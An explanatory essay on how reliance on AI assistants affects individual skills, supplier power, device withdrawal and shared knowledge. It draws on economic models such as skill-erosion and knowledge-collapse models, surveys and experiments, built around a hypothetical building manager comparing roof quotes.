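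Deming advises students to do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor and critic. This is sensible, but forcing people to do it hasn't clearly worked. Two experiments with American students found no significant benefit from making them try a task before they could use AI, or from stepping in when they seemed stuck. In another trial, an AI tutor helped American middle school pupils with the material they had practised only when they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. That rule made them do some of the work themselves, whether help came before or after they tried.

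Asking for explanations has more evidence behind it than trying first, and handing over the whole task has the worst record. Maria could ask the assistant what usually goes wrong with quotes for a slate roof, then read the three quotes herself. That would take longer than reading the assistant's recommendation, but the programmers' results suggest the extra time might be small.

Maria might not do this, though. In Liu's second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and 27 per cent had asked for hints or clarification. Among Contractor and Reyes's students, 49 per cent of AI users worked alongside it and 32 per cent let it do the work. Those students knew they would have to sit a test without AI, and their pay depended on how they did. Liu's participants expected neither a test nor a reward, which is closer to Maria's situation on an ordinary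 day.

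## What outsourced thinking costs and who controls the supply

On an ordinary day, Maria would probably take the assistant's recommendation and get on with her work, and she might be right to. The owners pay her to keep the building in repair, and they don't care whether she could compare three quotes alone. Over a longer period, she also has to consider that the supplier can raise the price, change the terms or switch the service off.

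### Which skills a tool makes more valuable

Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind because it lets people get further with less effort. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) turned this idea into a formal model in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. In the model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round, she may notice something worth improving. If she does, she puts effort into the improvement, which may fail. If it succeeds, she may or may not know how to get value from it. The job ends when she notices nothing more to improve.

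The model separates three skills that people usually lump together. Putting the figures from three quotes into one table takes implementation skill. Noticing that the top flat has leaked after every repair, so the gutters may be the real problem, takes opportunity judgment. Knowing whether bad gutters are a reason to put off the new roof takes payoff judgment.

When a tool makes implementation easier, the worker puts in less effort and still comes out ahead, and opportunity judgment becomes more valuable. In the simplest version of the model, a whole job is worth γM/(1 − γ), where γ is the chance of noticing an opportunity in each round and M is the net gain from each one. If a tool raises M from 10 to 15, someone with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement per job on average and gains 5, while someone with γ = 0.8 makes four and gains 20.

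Implementation skill loses value because the tool supplies it. Payoff judgment gains value only if the work succeeds more often with the tool than without it. In the model, people may reduce their effort so much that the work succeeds less often, leaving them fewer successes to exploit with good judgment.

Workers with less implementation skill gain most at first. In the worked version of the model, a worker's boost is the quality of the tool divided by her implementation skill, so someone half as skilled gets twice the boost. But each person's boost is multiplied by the number of opportunities she notices, and that number matters more as tools improve. Inequality therefore falls and then rises, provided workers initially differ enough in implementation skill. If they differ only in judgment, inequality rises from the start.

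Some evidence fits this. AI assistance in call centres helped new and less productive staff most. In a university debating competition, AI made weaker debaters clearer and improved stronger debaters' credibility and rebuttal. When Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory, gave any laboratory cheap machine vision, specialists in machine vision published less, and generalists who could spot uses for it gained more. But AI business advice in Kenya did not help the worst-performing small firms, so a user seems to need some minimum skill. Hardly any of these studies measured judgment separately from implementation, so they support the model only loosely.

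Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that better tools make full automation less attractive, because they raise the value of the human's judgment. This assumes that an automated system's judgment is fixed in advance and never better than the human's. That assumption is doubtful for AI agents that notice problems on their own and change course partway through a task. If an agent is better than Maria at suspecting the gutters, it replaces the skill that was supposed to become more valuable.

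The model also treats a person's skills as fixed, so they neither fade with disuse nor grow with practice. It includes no supplier, and it assumes that the tool costs nothing to buy, never fails and never changes owners.

### What a dependent user will pay

In a hypothetical case, a manager at first produces 100 units of work a day without an assistant and 150 with it. After years of use, she can produce only 70 when it is unavailable. If the assistant works for a share u of the time, her average output is 150u + 70(1 − u), which exceeds 100 whenever u is above (100 − 70)/(150 − 70), or 37.5 per cent. Any serious service works more often than that. One that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, nearly two days a year, lowers her average output by only 0.4 units a day.

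The price is a bigger worry than the downtime. The assistant adds 50 units a day when she first considers it, so she won't pay more than 50. Once she depends on it, she would lose 80 without it, so the supplier can charge up to 80. That increase of 30 is 75 times what she loses to downtime.

| Price per day | What she keeps while it works | Uptime needed to beat 100 | Would a newcomer subscribe? | Would a dependent user stay? |
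|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 37.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 130 | 62.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 110 | 87.5% | Yes, if it rarely fails | Yes |
| 65 | 85 | Impossible | No | Yes |
| 85 | 65 | Impossible | No | No |

The third column assumes that she also pays on the days it fails. In the row for 65, she would have been better off never starting, but stopping now would leave her worse off than continuing.

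The ceiling is 80 only if her skill never comes back or she has to decide based on this week alone. If she could relearn the work in a year, climbing steadily from 70 to 100 units a day, she would average 97 over five years after leaving, so she should leave once the price passes 53. The supplier would then lose most of its extra power. But an employer used to 150 units may not tolerate a year at an average of 85, so she may have to stay even if leaving would make her better off over the five years.

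How fast skills fade and return therefore matters. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a curve to an earlier review of 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using. Half of the eventual loss came within about 48 days for mental skills and about 106 days for physical ones. Maria still does part of the work, so her skills should fade more slowly than those of people who stopped altogether. The review measured forgetting, and relearning may happen at a different speed.

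In Krakauer's model, a well-trained person keeps her skill until the tool is available about 87 per cent of the time. Above that level the skill collapses, and it returns only if availability falls below about 38 per cent. Someone who never learned the skill will not acquire it while availability is above that lower level. Occasional outages therefore give far too little practice to restore a lost skill. These figures apply to tools whose workings a user can more or less rebuild in her head, such as a map or an abacus. With a tool too opaque for that, such as satellite navigation, the skill collapses however good it was. Krakauer thinks a language model strengthens only people who reconstruct and verify its output. The exact thresholds depend on the settings of Krakauer's model. Krakauer rates the evidence that people settle into two separate states as moderate and indirect.

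Workforces can get stuck in the same way. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, simulated people who copy colleagues who seem to be doing better, and whose skills grow with practice and fade with AI use. On a scale where an expert working alone earns 1, experts adopt AI only when using it earns more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they go back only if using it earns less than 0.32, at the model's default rates. The threshold is so low because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, and has to relearn enough to look worth copying before she returns to AI herself.

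Lambiotte then simulated a period of low prices by doubling the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 and later returning it to 0.6. Everyone gradually went back to working alone when the period lasted 15 units of time, but nobody did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. Faster erosion shortened the time needed to trap the population, but only faster relearning made it easier to escape.

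The model isn't calibrated to any data, so the four months are not a forecast. Its workers never plan ahead, which makes them easier to trap than someone who works out the total over five years. Still, it shows how a supplier could profit from a cheap introductory period even if no customer did anything foolish.

### Failures at bad moments

Average downtime also doesn't show when failures happen. To extend the illustration, suppose the manager works 200 days a year and the assistant fails on one of them, so she loses 80 units. Suppose too that two days a year bring an emergency, such as a storm that strips part of the roof, when she would lose 5,000 without help. If outages strike at random, emergencies add an expected 50 units to her yearly losses. If a storm also knocks out the mobile network one time in ten, they add 1,000, although total downtime grows by only about a fifth of a day.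 Krakauer argues more generally that, for someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, keeping the skill is worthwhile unless the tool's chance of failing is close to zero.

An outage is worse when everyone's assistant fails together. If only Maria's goes down, she can call a colleague, but in a shared outage the colleague and the roofer's office are struggling too.

Outages can cut off many people at once. In June 2025, ChatGPT failed for many of its users for more than ten hours. That October, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted banks, games, messaging apps and smart-home devices for most of a day. In November, an oversized file at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT, Claude and X unreachable for many people for several hours. Someone who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude as insurance could have lost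 them at the same time. These outages only irritated most users. Nobody has a good estimate of how much they harmed people whose unaided skills had already faded, but that harm should grow as people rely more on these services.

Making the service more reliable doesn't entirely solve this. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose workers have to take over when its AI fails. The better the AI, the less often workers have to take over, and the fewer chances they get to maintain their skills. The firm can preserve those skills by keeping workers involved, but that slows today's work. It also has a reason to do too little of this, because a worker whose skills it has helped maintain can leave for a competitor.

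### When the supplier withdraws the product

When a company withdraws a device, the harm to users depends mostly on whether they can switch to something else. In April 2024 the start-up Humane began shipping the AI Pin, a small computer that people clipped to their clothes and talked to, for $699 plus $24 a month. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million and gave customers ten days' notice before cutting the pins off from its servers. The pins could then no longer answer questions, make calls or send messages, and only recent buyers could get a refund. People lost their money and their stored data, but few had organized their work around the device, and a phone could do nearly everything it did.

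When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. So many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, and Sam Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be several hundred thousand people.

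Many of the protesters missed the model's warmth and style, and some described losing a friend. That loss was real, but it doesn't show that they could no longer think without the model, since its replacement could do the same tasks. People who had tuned their prompts and routines to the old model had a more practical complaint, because the change disrupted how they worked.

Implants are the hardest case because their users can't switch. Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude sense of light and dark. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, more than 350 people received one, and the company began phasing it out in 2019. An IEEE Spectrum investigation, excerpted by Science Friday, opens with Barbara Campbell, who had lost her sight in her thirties. She had used her implant for four years when it beeped and shut down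 as she was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station, changing trains at rush hour.

Campbell's implant didn't make her natural sight any worse, so in the illustration's terms she went back to 100, not 70. But someone who has organised her life around seeing light and dark is less prepared for darkness than she was before the implant, and she still has a device in her eye that no longer works. The philosopher Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what a company owes people once its devices have become part of them.

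Other neurotechnology companies besides Second Sight have failed or given up on their products, according to a Nature feature excerpted by The Living Library. One was Nuvectra, which had sold spinal stimulators for chronic pain to at least 3,000 people before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Researchers at the University of Basel call the result "neuroabandonment" and point out that patients often come to regard an implant as part of their body and identity, so losing support for it is harder on them than the end of an ordinary treatment.

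People can lose support for a brain implant even when its maker stays in business. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026), writing in the North Carolina Law Review, describe trial volunteers who benefit from brain implants but routinely lose maintenance, programming and replacement parts when the study ends. Their symptoms may then worsen quickly or rebound. UNB, a news agency, reports that one operation to replace a battery can cost more than $15,000, and that insurers usually don't cover upkeep for experimental devices. One patient, who had joined a trial of deep brain stimulation as a last resort, went four months without a working device until a hospital helped her. The US Food and Drug Administration requires researchers to explain the clinical risks to volunteers but doesn't require a plan for their long-term care.

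If Kurzweil's cloud link is ever built, its users will be in a position much like these patients', with the added problem that the company will run part of the device in its own data centre.

### How firmly suppliers hold their users

A supplier can charge a dependent customer more only if she can't switch to a rival. Losing the skill ties Maria to having some assistant, but not to one company. Her appointments, preferences and past conversations might tie her to one, because a new assistant would have to learn them again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that this makes switching hard, and emotionally hard too when the history includes confidences and worries. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls AI memory the most potent lock-in so far created, stronger than that of ordinary business software.

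The evidence doesn't yet show that suppliers of AI assistants can exploit their users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. About 58 per cent used ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25 per cent used Gemini, so the market is concentrated. But four in five had tried a second assistant, and 43 per cent regularly used different assistants for different kinds of task. People who move between suppliers that easily are hard to exploit. They might still find it difficult to leave an assistant after years of use, and many of these accounts were only a year or two old.

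Prices haven't followed the pattern in the illustration either. ChatGPT's standard paid plan cost $20 a month when it launched in February 2023, and it still did three years later, when it gave access to far better models. OpenAI added more expensive tiers, such as the $200 plan in December 2024, without replacing it. Competition should produce this result, but a company would also do this during the period of low prices in Lambiotte's model, and OpenAI was losing money throughout those years. We therefore can't tell from steady prices which of the two is happening.

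A supplier can also make the service worse without changing the price, for example by lowering usage limits or adding adverts. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States. People on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan saw them, while Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, did not. OpenAI said that it labelled the adverts, kept them separate from the answers and didn't let them influence what ChatGPT wrote.

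Zou asked people about answers that someone has paid to change, which are much more troubling than an advert under an answer. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. Their choices imply that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, $11.20 to stop people reading their conversations, and $2.97 to stop the company training its models on them. However, people are often freer with imaginary money. Zou also works for Profound, a company that helps brands track how they appear in AI answers.

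If the figure is roughly right, it should worry people who dislike adverts. Facebook took in about $68 from each user in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2023, nearly $23 a month, almost all of it from advertising. An assistant that earned a third of that from adverts would make more than the average user would pay to remove them. The amount users would pay also stayed flat as tasks became more sensitive, whereas their dislike of human readers rose. People may not realise that a sponsored answer matters more when they are choosing a surgeon than when they are choosing a film.

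Users of an ordinary search engine can at least compare several results, but Maria asked for a recommendation and got one roofer's name. A rule that requires ads to be labelled will apply to a roofer who buys a box under the answer. It will do much less about an assistant that has learned to favour certain firms because doing so earns its maker money.

### Who can afford a good extender

On a call with investors in July 2025, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people without AI glasses, or some other way to interact with AI, would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with those they worked with or competed against. Meta sells AI glasses, so he had a commercial reason to say this. Someone with no access to good AI may well fall behind a colleague who has it. There is far less reason to think that the glasses matter, because a phone reaches the same models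 and the glasses save only seconds in asking a question.

He was right that the disadvantage depends on what other people have. If every other manager produces 150 units a day, the owners will soon expect 150, and a manager who prefers to produce 100 and keep her skill will look slow. Rising expectations push people to subscribe even if they would all rather have stayed as they were.

Free plans reduce the inequality, and most people use them. In Zou's survey, about a third of ChatGPT and Claude users and fewer than a fifth of Gemini users had a paid plan. Employers and schools pay for many of the paid plans, including nearly three-quarters of Copilot's. A worker may therefore lose her assistant, and everything it has stored about her, on the day she loses her job, when she most needs to show what she can do.

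A person can also lose an extender because she can no longer pay for it, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that nobody should take it away for that reason. Autonomy, a British research institute, applies the extended mind thesis to the same problem and asks what it means to pay a monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind, and to find adverts in it. It proposes subsidised devices, publicly funded AI and a public agency modelled on a health service, and compares these tools with water and electricity utilities, which many cities own.

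The comparison with utilities doesn't depend on the claim that a device can be part of its user's mind. Cities took over water companies because people couldn't do without water and had only one supplier. AI assistants don't meet that test yet, because users can still choose among several suppliers. Public ownership would also transfer the power to cut off service rather than remove it, and some people would trust a government with the record of their thoughts even less than they trust OpenAI.

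### Remedies and their limits

Making memories portable is the most direct answer to lock-in. If Maria could move her history to another assistant in an afternoon, no supplier could charge much more than its rivals. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts that strong portability rights, combined with shared technical standards, would weaken the hold of the leading firms. European Union law already lets people who switch suppliers take the personal data they provided with them. Regulators interpret this as covering what a person typed and did, but not what the company inferred from it. Those inferences are much of what makes an old assistant better than a new one.

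*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes that people gather their own data from many services and let an AI of their choice work on it. It acknowledges that exporting the data is cumbersome, and that sending it all to one cloud provider could give that provider more information about the user than any single platform had. Its long-term solution is to keep the data and the model on the user's own machine.

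A local model runs on a computer the user owns, so the supplier can't raise its price, change it without warning or put adverts in it, and it keeps working when the network fails. But it is usually weaker than the best cloud models, needs decent hardware and someone to maintain it, and has no information about events after its training unless it can search.

A local model may be useful even if it goes unused. In the earlier illustration, if a free local model let the manager produce 130 units a day, compared with 150 using the cloud service, losing the cloud service would reduce her daily output by 20 units instead of 80. The supplier could then charge at most the value of those 20 units. The local model would not improve her unaided skill, so she would still produce only 70 units on a day when her laptop was broken.

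Portability and local models don't change that number, which only practice raises. Hernández-Orallo and Vold want designers to build extenders that can be removed without disabling the user. They also propose certifying what happens when an extender stops working. For an assistant, that would mean measuring people's work before they start using it, again after months of use with the assistant switched off, and once more after a period of relearning. Companies have the least reason to run the last test, whose result determines whether the price ceiling in the illustration is closer to 53 or 80.

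Regular practice could work like insurance. If working alone one day in ten is enough to keep the manager's solo output at 100, her average output falls from 150 to 145, but she can refuse any price above 50. Nobody has shown that one day in ten is enough. The best parallel comes from airline pilots. Krakauer notes that their manual flying depends much more on how recently they flew by hand than on their total experience, so the practice has to continue.

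Not everyone needs to keep every skill, but it matters who keeps them. In Lambiotte's simulations, two workforces with the same number of AI users and the same average skill could end up with one fully dependent on AI and the other working independently again. Skill held by someone who still worked without AI contributed about three times as much to the workforce's recovery as the same skill held by an AI user, whose skill was already fading. A firm with twenty managers might do better to keep four of them practising properly than to have all twenty practise occasionally.

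Implants need a different remedy, because practice can't replace the sight a patient gets from a device. Foulkes and colleagues argue for guaranteed access to a beneficial device after a trial ends. But a bankrupt company can't keep that promise, so the guarantee depends on money set aside beforehand. The University of Freiburg's *Comment in Nature with Prof. Thomas Stieglitz* describes an international group's proposal for what to do when a maker disappears, including the question of who takes over technical support. Requiring makers to deposit designs, software and spare parts with a third party before the first operation would help, though somebody would still need the skill to use them. The cost might also stop small companies from running trials, which would leave some patients without an implant.

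Lawmakers have so far focused more on what companies learn from the brain than on whether the device keeps working. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record brain waves, to delete the data it held on a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025, with Connecticut's rules applying from July 2026.

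The American laws differ in what they cover. Connecticut's covers only signals from the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), so it would probably not apply to a wristband or a device like AlterEgo that reads nerves elsewhere in the body. California's excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. Two years of conversations with her assistant may reveal far more about Maria's thinking than a headset could detect from her scalp, yet only the ordinary privacy rules apply to the assistant. None of these laws limits what a supplier may charge or specifies what it owes customers when it switches off a service.

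UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is broader than the national laws. It asks governments to keep the technology affordable and inclusive, advises against non-medical use by children, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. But governments face no penalty for ignoring it, and patients whose implants shut down can't sue anyone under it.

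## What passive use does to shared knowledge

Maria's habits affect other people too. If she reads the three roof quotes and notices that one leaves out the scaffolding, she may ask about it on a forum for building managers or mention it in a review. Other managers and companies that train AI on public text can then use what she writes. If she forwards the assistant's recommendation instead, she may get just as good a roof, but nobody else learns anything from it.

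Suppose that comparing quotes takes £30 worth of her time and saves her £40, and that her questions and reviews are worth 5 pence to each of about 1,000 other managers, who do the same for her. She gains £10 from her own work and £50 from theirs. Now an assistant gets her £30 of the £40 saving for free. Reading the quotes herself would save only £10 more for the same £30 of time, so she stops, and her own gain rises from £10 to £30. When the other managers stop as well, she loses the £50. Each manager has made a sensible choice, but they all end up £30 worse off.

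### How the common stock runs down

Three MIT researchers, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turned this problem into a model. A good decision in the model takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how slate roofs fail and what a fair quote includes. Context-specific knowledge is about one person's case, such as the state of Maria's gutters. Each generation goes through the same steps:

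1. People inherit the community's stock of general knowledge and decide how much effort to put into learning.
2. Their effort teaches them about their own cases and, as a by-product, yields a little general knowledge.
3. An AI agent gives each of them advice about her own case.
4. They make their decisions.
5. The community pools the by-products and passes the stock on to the next generation.

In step 1, people think only about their own cases. One person's contribution is too small to change the stock of shared knowledge, and it arrives too late to help her. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She gets a working system, but gains little from writing up the fix for strangers.

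Better advice from the AI reduces the effort Maria puts into learning about her own gutters, because what she learns adds less to what the AI has already told her. A larger stock of general knowledge increases that effort, because facts about her gutters are more useful if she knows how gutters affect roofs.

The model measures the stock by its precision, X. The higher X is, the closer the community's shared beliefs are likely to be to the truth. If people's learning adds L, and the world changes at a rate S that makes old knowledge out of date, the next generation inherits a stock given by:

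1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + S

With X = 4, L = 1 and S = 0.05, the right side is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the stock stays at 4. If AI advice permanently halves people's learning, the stock gradually falls to about 2.9. By the model's formula, the chance that a shared belief is close enough to be useful then falls from 95 to 91 per cent.

That is a modest loss. Suppose Maria used to be right about her own building 80 per cent of the time and the assistant raises this to 95 per cent. In the simplest version of the model she has to get both kinds of knowledge right, so her success rate rises from 76 per cent to 91 at first, then drifts down to 87. The stock of general knowledge would have to fall below about 1.7 before she did worse than she had without an assistant, and that threshold doesn't count the effort she saves. The danger is that the decline reinforces itself, because people with less general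 knowledge gain less from learning and so do less of it.

Whether the fall stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning drops, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10 per cent drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third. When the stock of knowledge is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. At an elasticity of 6, maintaining a stock one-tenth the size takes a hundredth of the effort, but people put in only a thousandth.

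Below 4, even a tiny stock of shared knowledge grows back to a stable level, though more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, a large starting stock sustains itself, but a small one shrinks to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. More accurate advice raises the starting stock needed to avoid collapse, and past a certain accuracy every starting point leads to collapse, leaving Maria with excellent advice about her gutters that she doesn't know how to use.

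People's welfare therefore tends to rise with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then fall. In a very large community with an elasticity above 4, the accuracy that is best for welfare is more than 80 per cent of the accuracy that causes collapse, so a regulator who can measure neither has little room for error.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately make the AI's advice less accurate. If the stock of shared knowledge had already fallen too far, regulators would first suppress the advice completely until the stock recovered, then cap its accuracy permanently. This policy ranks highest because the model compares policies by average welfare over an endless future, which gives no weight to harm during the suppression, such as harm to patients who needed an accurate diagnosis. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls the remedy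 politically infeasible and prefers better pooling of validated human knowledge. Pooling also raises welfare in the original model, and it doesn't require anyone to receive worse advice.

### What the result depends on

According to the critique, nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, either. It can't be calculated from the fall in study time on the online maths platform, because no one knows how far chatbots had reduced the students' reward for studying. The threshold for collapse can also change. If people's contributions to general knowledge fall only half as fast as their effort, the elasticity must exceed 8.

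The model also assumes that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. That is true for a doctor who can see the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease, but not for Maria, whose route around the roadworks gets her to the boiler whether or not she knows any geography. The more an assistant supplies both kinds of knowledge in one finished answer, the less a person's own ignorance harms her, at least while the assistant is right.

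In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations each consist of identical people and never overlap. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, like the elder in Igloolik who took over from the GPS. They also include people who contribute for other reasons, such as salaried researchers and hobbyists who enjoy correcting others. These people wouldn't stop contributing just because Maria's assistant had improved, although they would need somewhere to publish and readers to write for.

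### Fewer visits to the sources

Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its American search results in May 2024. The Pew Research Center then tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month (Thubron, *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*). People clicked an ordinary link 8 per cent of the time when a summary appeared, about half the rate without one (Fortune, 2025). This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because they may appear mostly on questions that a short answer can settle.

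*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and closed the gap on the page, while the others saw Google as usual. On the roughly 42 per cent of searches that triggered a summary, people clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search with the summary and 0.61 without it. Averaged over all searches, that is about one lost visit for every ten searches. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike.

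In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that clicks fell by 39.8 per cent and that links inside the summaries produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks. People whose summaries were removed rated their searches no worse, so the summaries reduced visits to websites without making users noticeably happier. But the survey measured impressions, and people may not notice saving a few seconds.

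The effect on a single large website is smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly didn't yet have the summaries. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5 per cent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the fall among Americans could be as high as 14 per cent.

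Most readers of Wikipedia never write anything, so fewer visits don't necessarily mean less shared knowledge. Contributions are a better measure, and the evidence on them is mixed. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the site didn't lose only repetitive questions. The evidence that people edit Wikipedia less is weaker than the evidence that they read it less. On Reddit, a discussion site, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews increased comments and the number of people commenting. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit gains because the summaries cite it often,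 following its data-sharing agreement with Google.

### Thinner and more similar contributions

Passive users may still contribute to shared knowledge, but their contributions may be less useful to others. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments that Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran with more than 10,000 people. Participants learned about an everyday topic, such as growing vegetables, from a chatbot or a web search, and then wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot users' advice contained fewer concrete facts and was more similar to one another's, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*.

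In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing its source. They found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, infoDOCKET (2025) reports. The difference remained when Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, so receiving a finished summary caused at least part of it. Adding links to the chatbot's answers didn't help much. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* (Science News Explores) reports that only about one in four of some 800 people clicked any of them.

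These experiments come closer than the click studies to measuring what Maria would pass on to another manager. Their main weakness is that participants had little incentive to give good advice. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the friend was hypothetical at first and that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Contractor and Reyes's students, who had a test and pay at stake, learned more with AI. But nobody pays Maria for a good forum post, so the participants with less incentive may better predict what she would share.

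Similar contributions also harm shared knowledge, because a group benefits from many opinions only if people make different mistakes. If a hundred managers all repeat one assistant's view of slate, their agreement is little better evidence than a single opinion.

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8 per cent more novel when the writer could request up to five of these ideas than when the writer had no AI help, and the weakest writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were more like one another. As with the managers' reviews, the AI helped individuals but made their collective work less varied.

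Other experiments also suggest that writing with AI can make people's work more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more similar when people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback, but not with an untuned one. The similarity came from the model's sentences, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. In a Cornell study of 118 people in India and the United States, AI writing suggestions shifted the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. Kosmyna's team also found that ChatGPT users' essays resembled one another.

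All of these people used a single model for a short time. An assistant that has learned its user's habits might make writing more varied, or at least make each person's writing more consistently their own. AI may also lead people to read more widely. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people's ordinary browsing, reports findings consistent with chatbot users exploring more as individuals.

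A second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, suggests specialised AI as a possible remedy. In the model, AI learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. Specialised systems that learn from local or topic-specific data improve learning in all the environments studied, while replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one subject. By this argument, a roofers' assistant and a gardeners' assistant would serve people better than one assistant for everything.

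### What AI adds to the stock

So far the comparison has been with people who would otherwise have worked things out, but many wouldn't have. If someone would never have read about roofs, no one loses anything when an assistant tells her to check the gutters. Maths pupils in Sierra Leone gained from an AI tutor in lessons that a teacher still led. Summaries can also support a source instead of replacing it. In an experiment in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, students watching a video did better on an immediate test if they also had AI-written summaries or mind maps.

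AI can also make checking faster. Volunteers on a forum may take days to notice that an answer contradicts the building regulations, while a program could compare every answer with the regulations in minutes. In the original model, this counts as better pooling of what people know. Acemoglu and colleagues tested a version of the model in which AI gives better advice and pools knowledge better at the same time. The pooling can make up for the lost effort only if it improves fast enough as the advice improves. The more readily people cut their effort, the faster the pooling has to improve.

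AI now also produces general knowledge. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) recounts how, in early September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The baseline model rules this out because only people add to its stock of general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues considered this possibility in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of knowledge in every generation, whatever people do. The stock then can't fall to zero, but better advice still reduces human effort and leaves the stock lower than it would otherwise have been. How much lower depends on the size of AI's contribution. In the earlier illustration, people added 1 per generation and held the stock at 4. If AI added 10, the stock would settle at 10 without any human learning and at about 10.3 with it. The model's mathematics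 would still hold, but hardly anything would depend on Maria's reviews.

AI can most easily add to shared knowledge without human reports where a machine can check the result. A proof checker, for example, verifies every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass. No such program can check a claim about how well slate lasts on a windy corner. Someone has to report, years later, that the roof leaked. If nobody does, the next model has only older reports and other models' text to learn from, and training largely on other models' text can make a model worse. Shared knowledge about roofs, medicine and local matters generally therefore still depends on people's reports, unless sensors and automated experiments take over the reporting too.

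### When solving a problem no longer brings understanding

The extension also assumes that people can use whatever AI adds to the stock of shared knowledge, but they may not be able to use a theorem that nobody understands. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published about a week after the Millennium Prize result, presents a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, and they see potential in it for genuine study. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because they regard a solution as "only a tool and proxy" for what mathematicians are really after, which is insight into why things are true.

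The signatories describe how a mathematical solution used to become shared knowledge. Mathematicians discussed it, simplified it and gave talks about it, until a textbook could explain it to students. Some ideas eventually reached the whole population. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. The signatories fear that if AI companies announce solutions faster than people can absorb them, nobody will do this work and people will stop passing ideas on.

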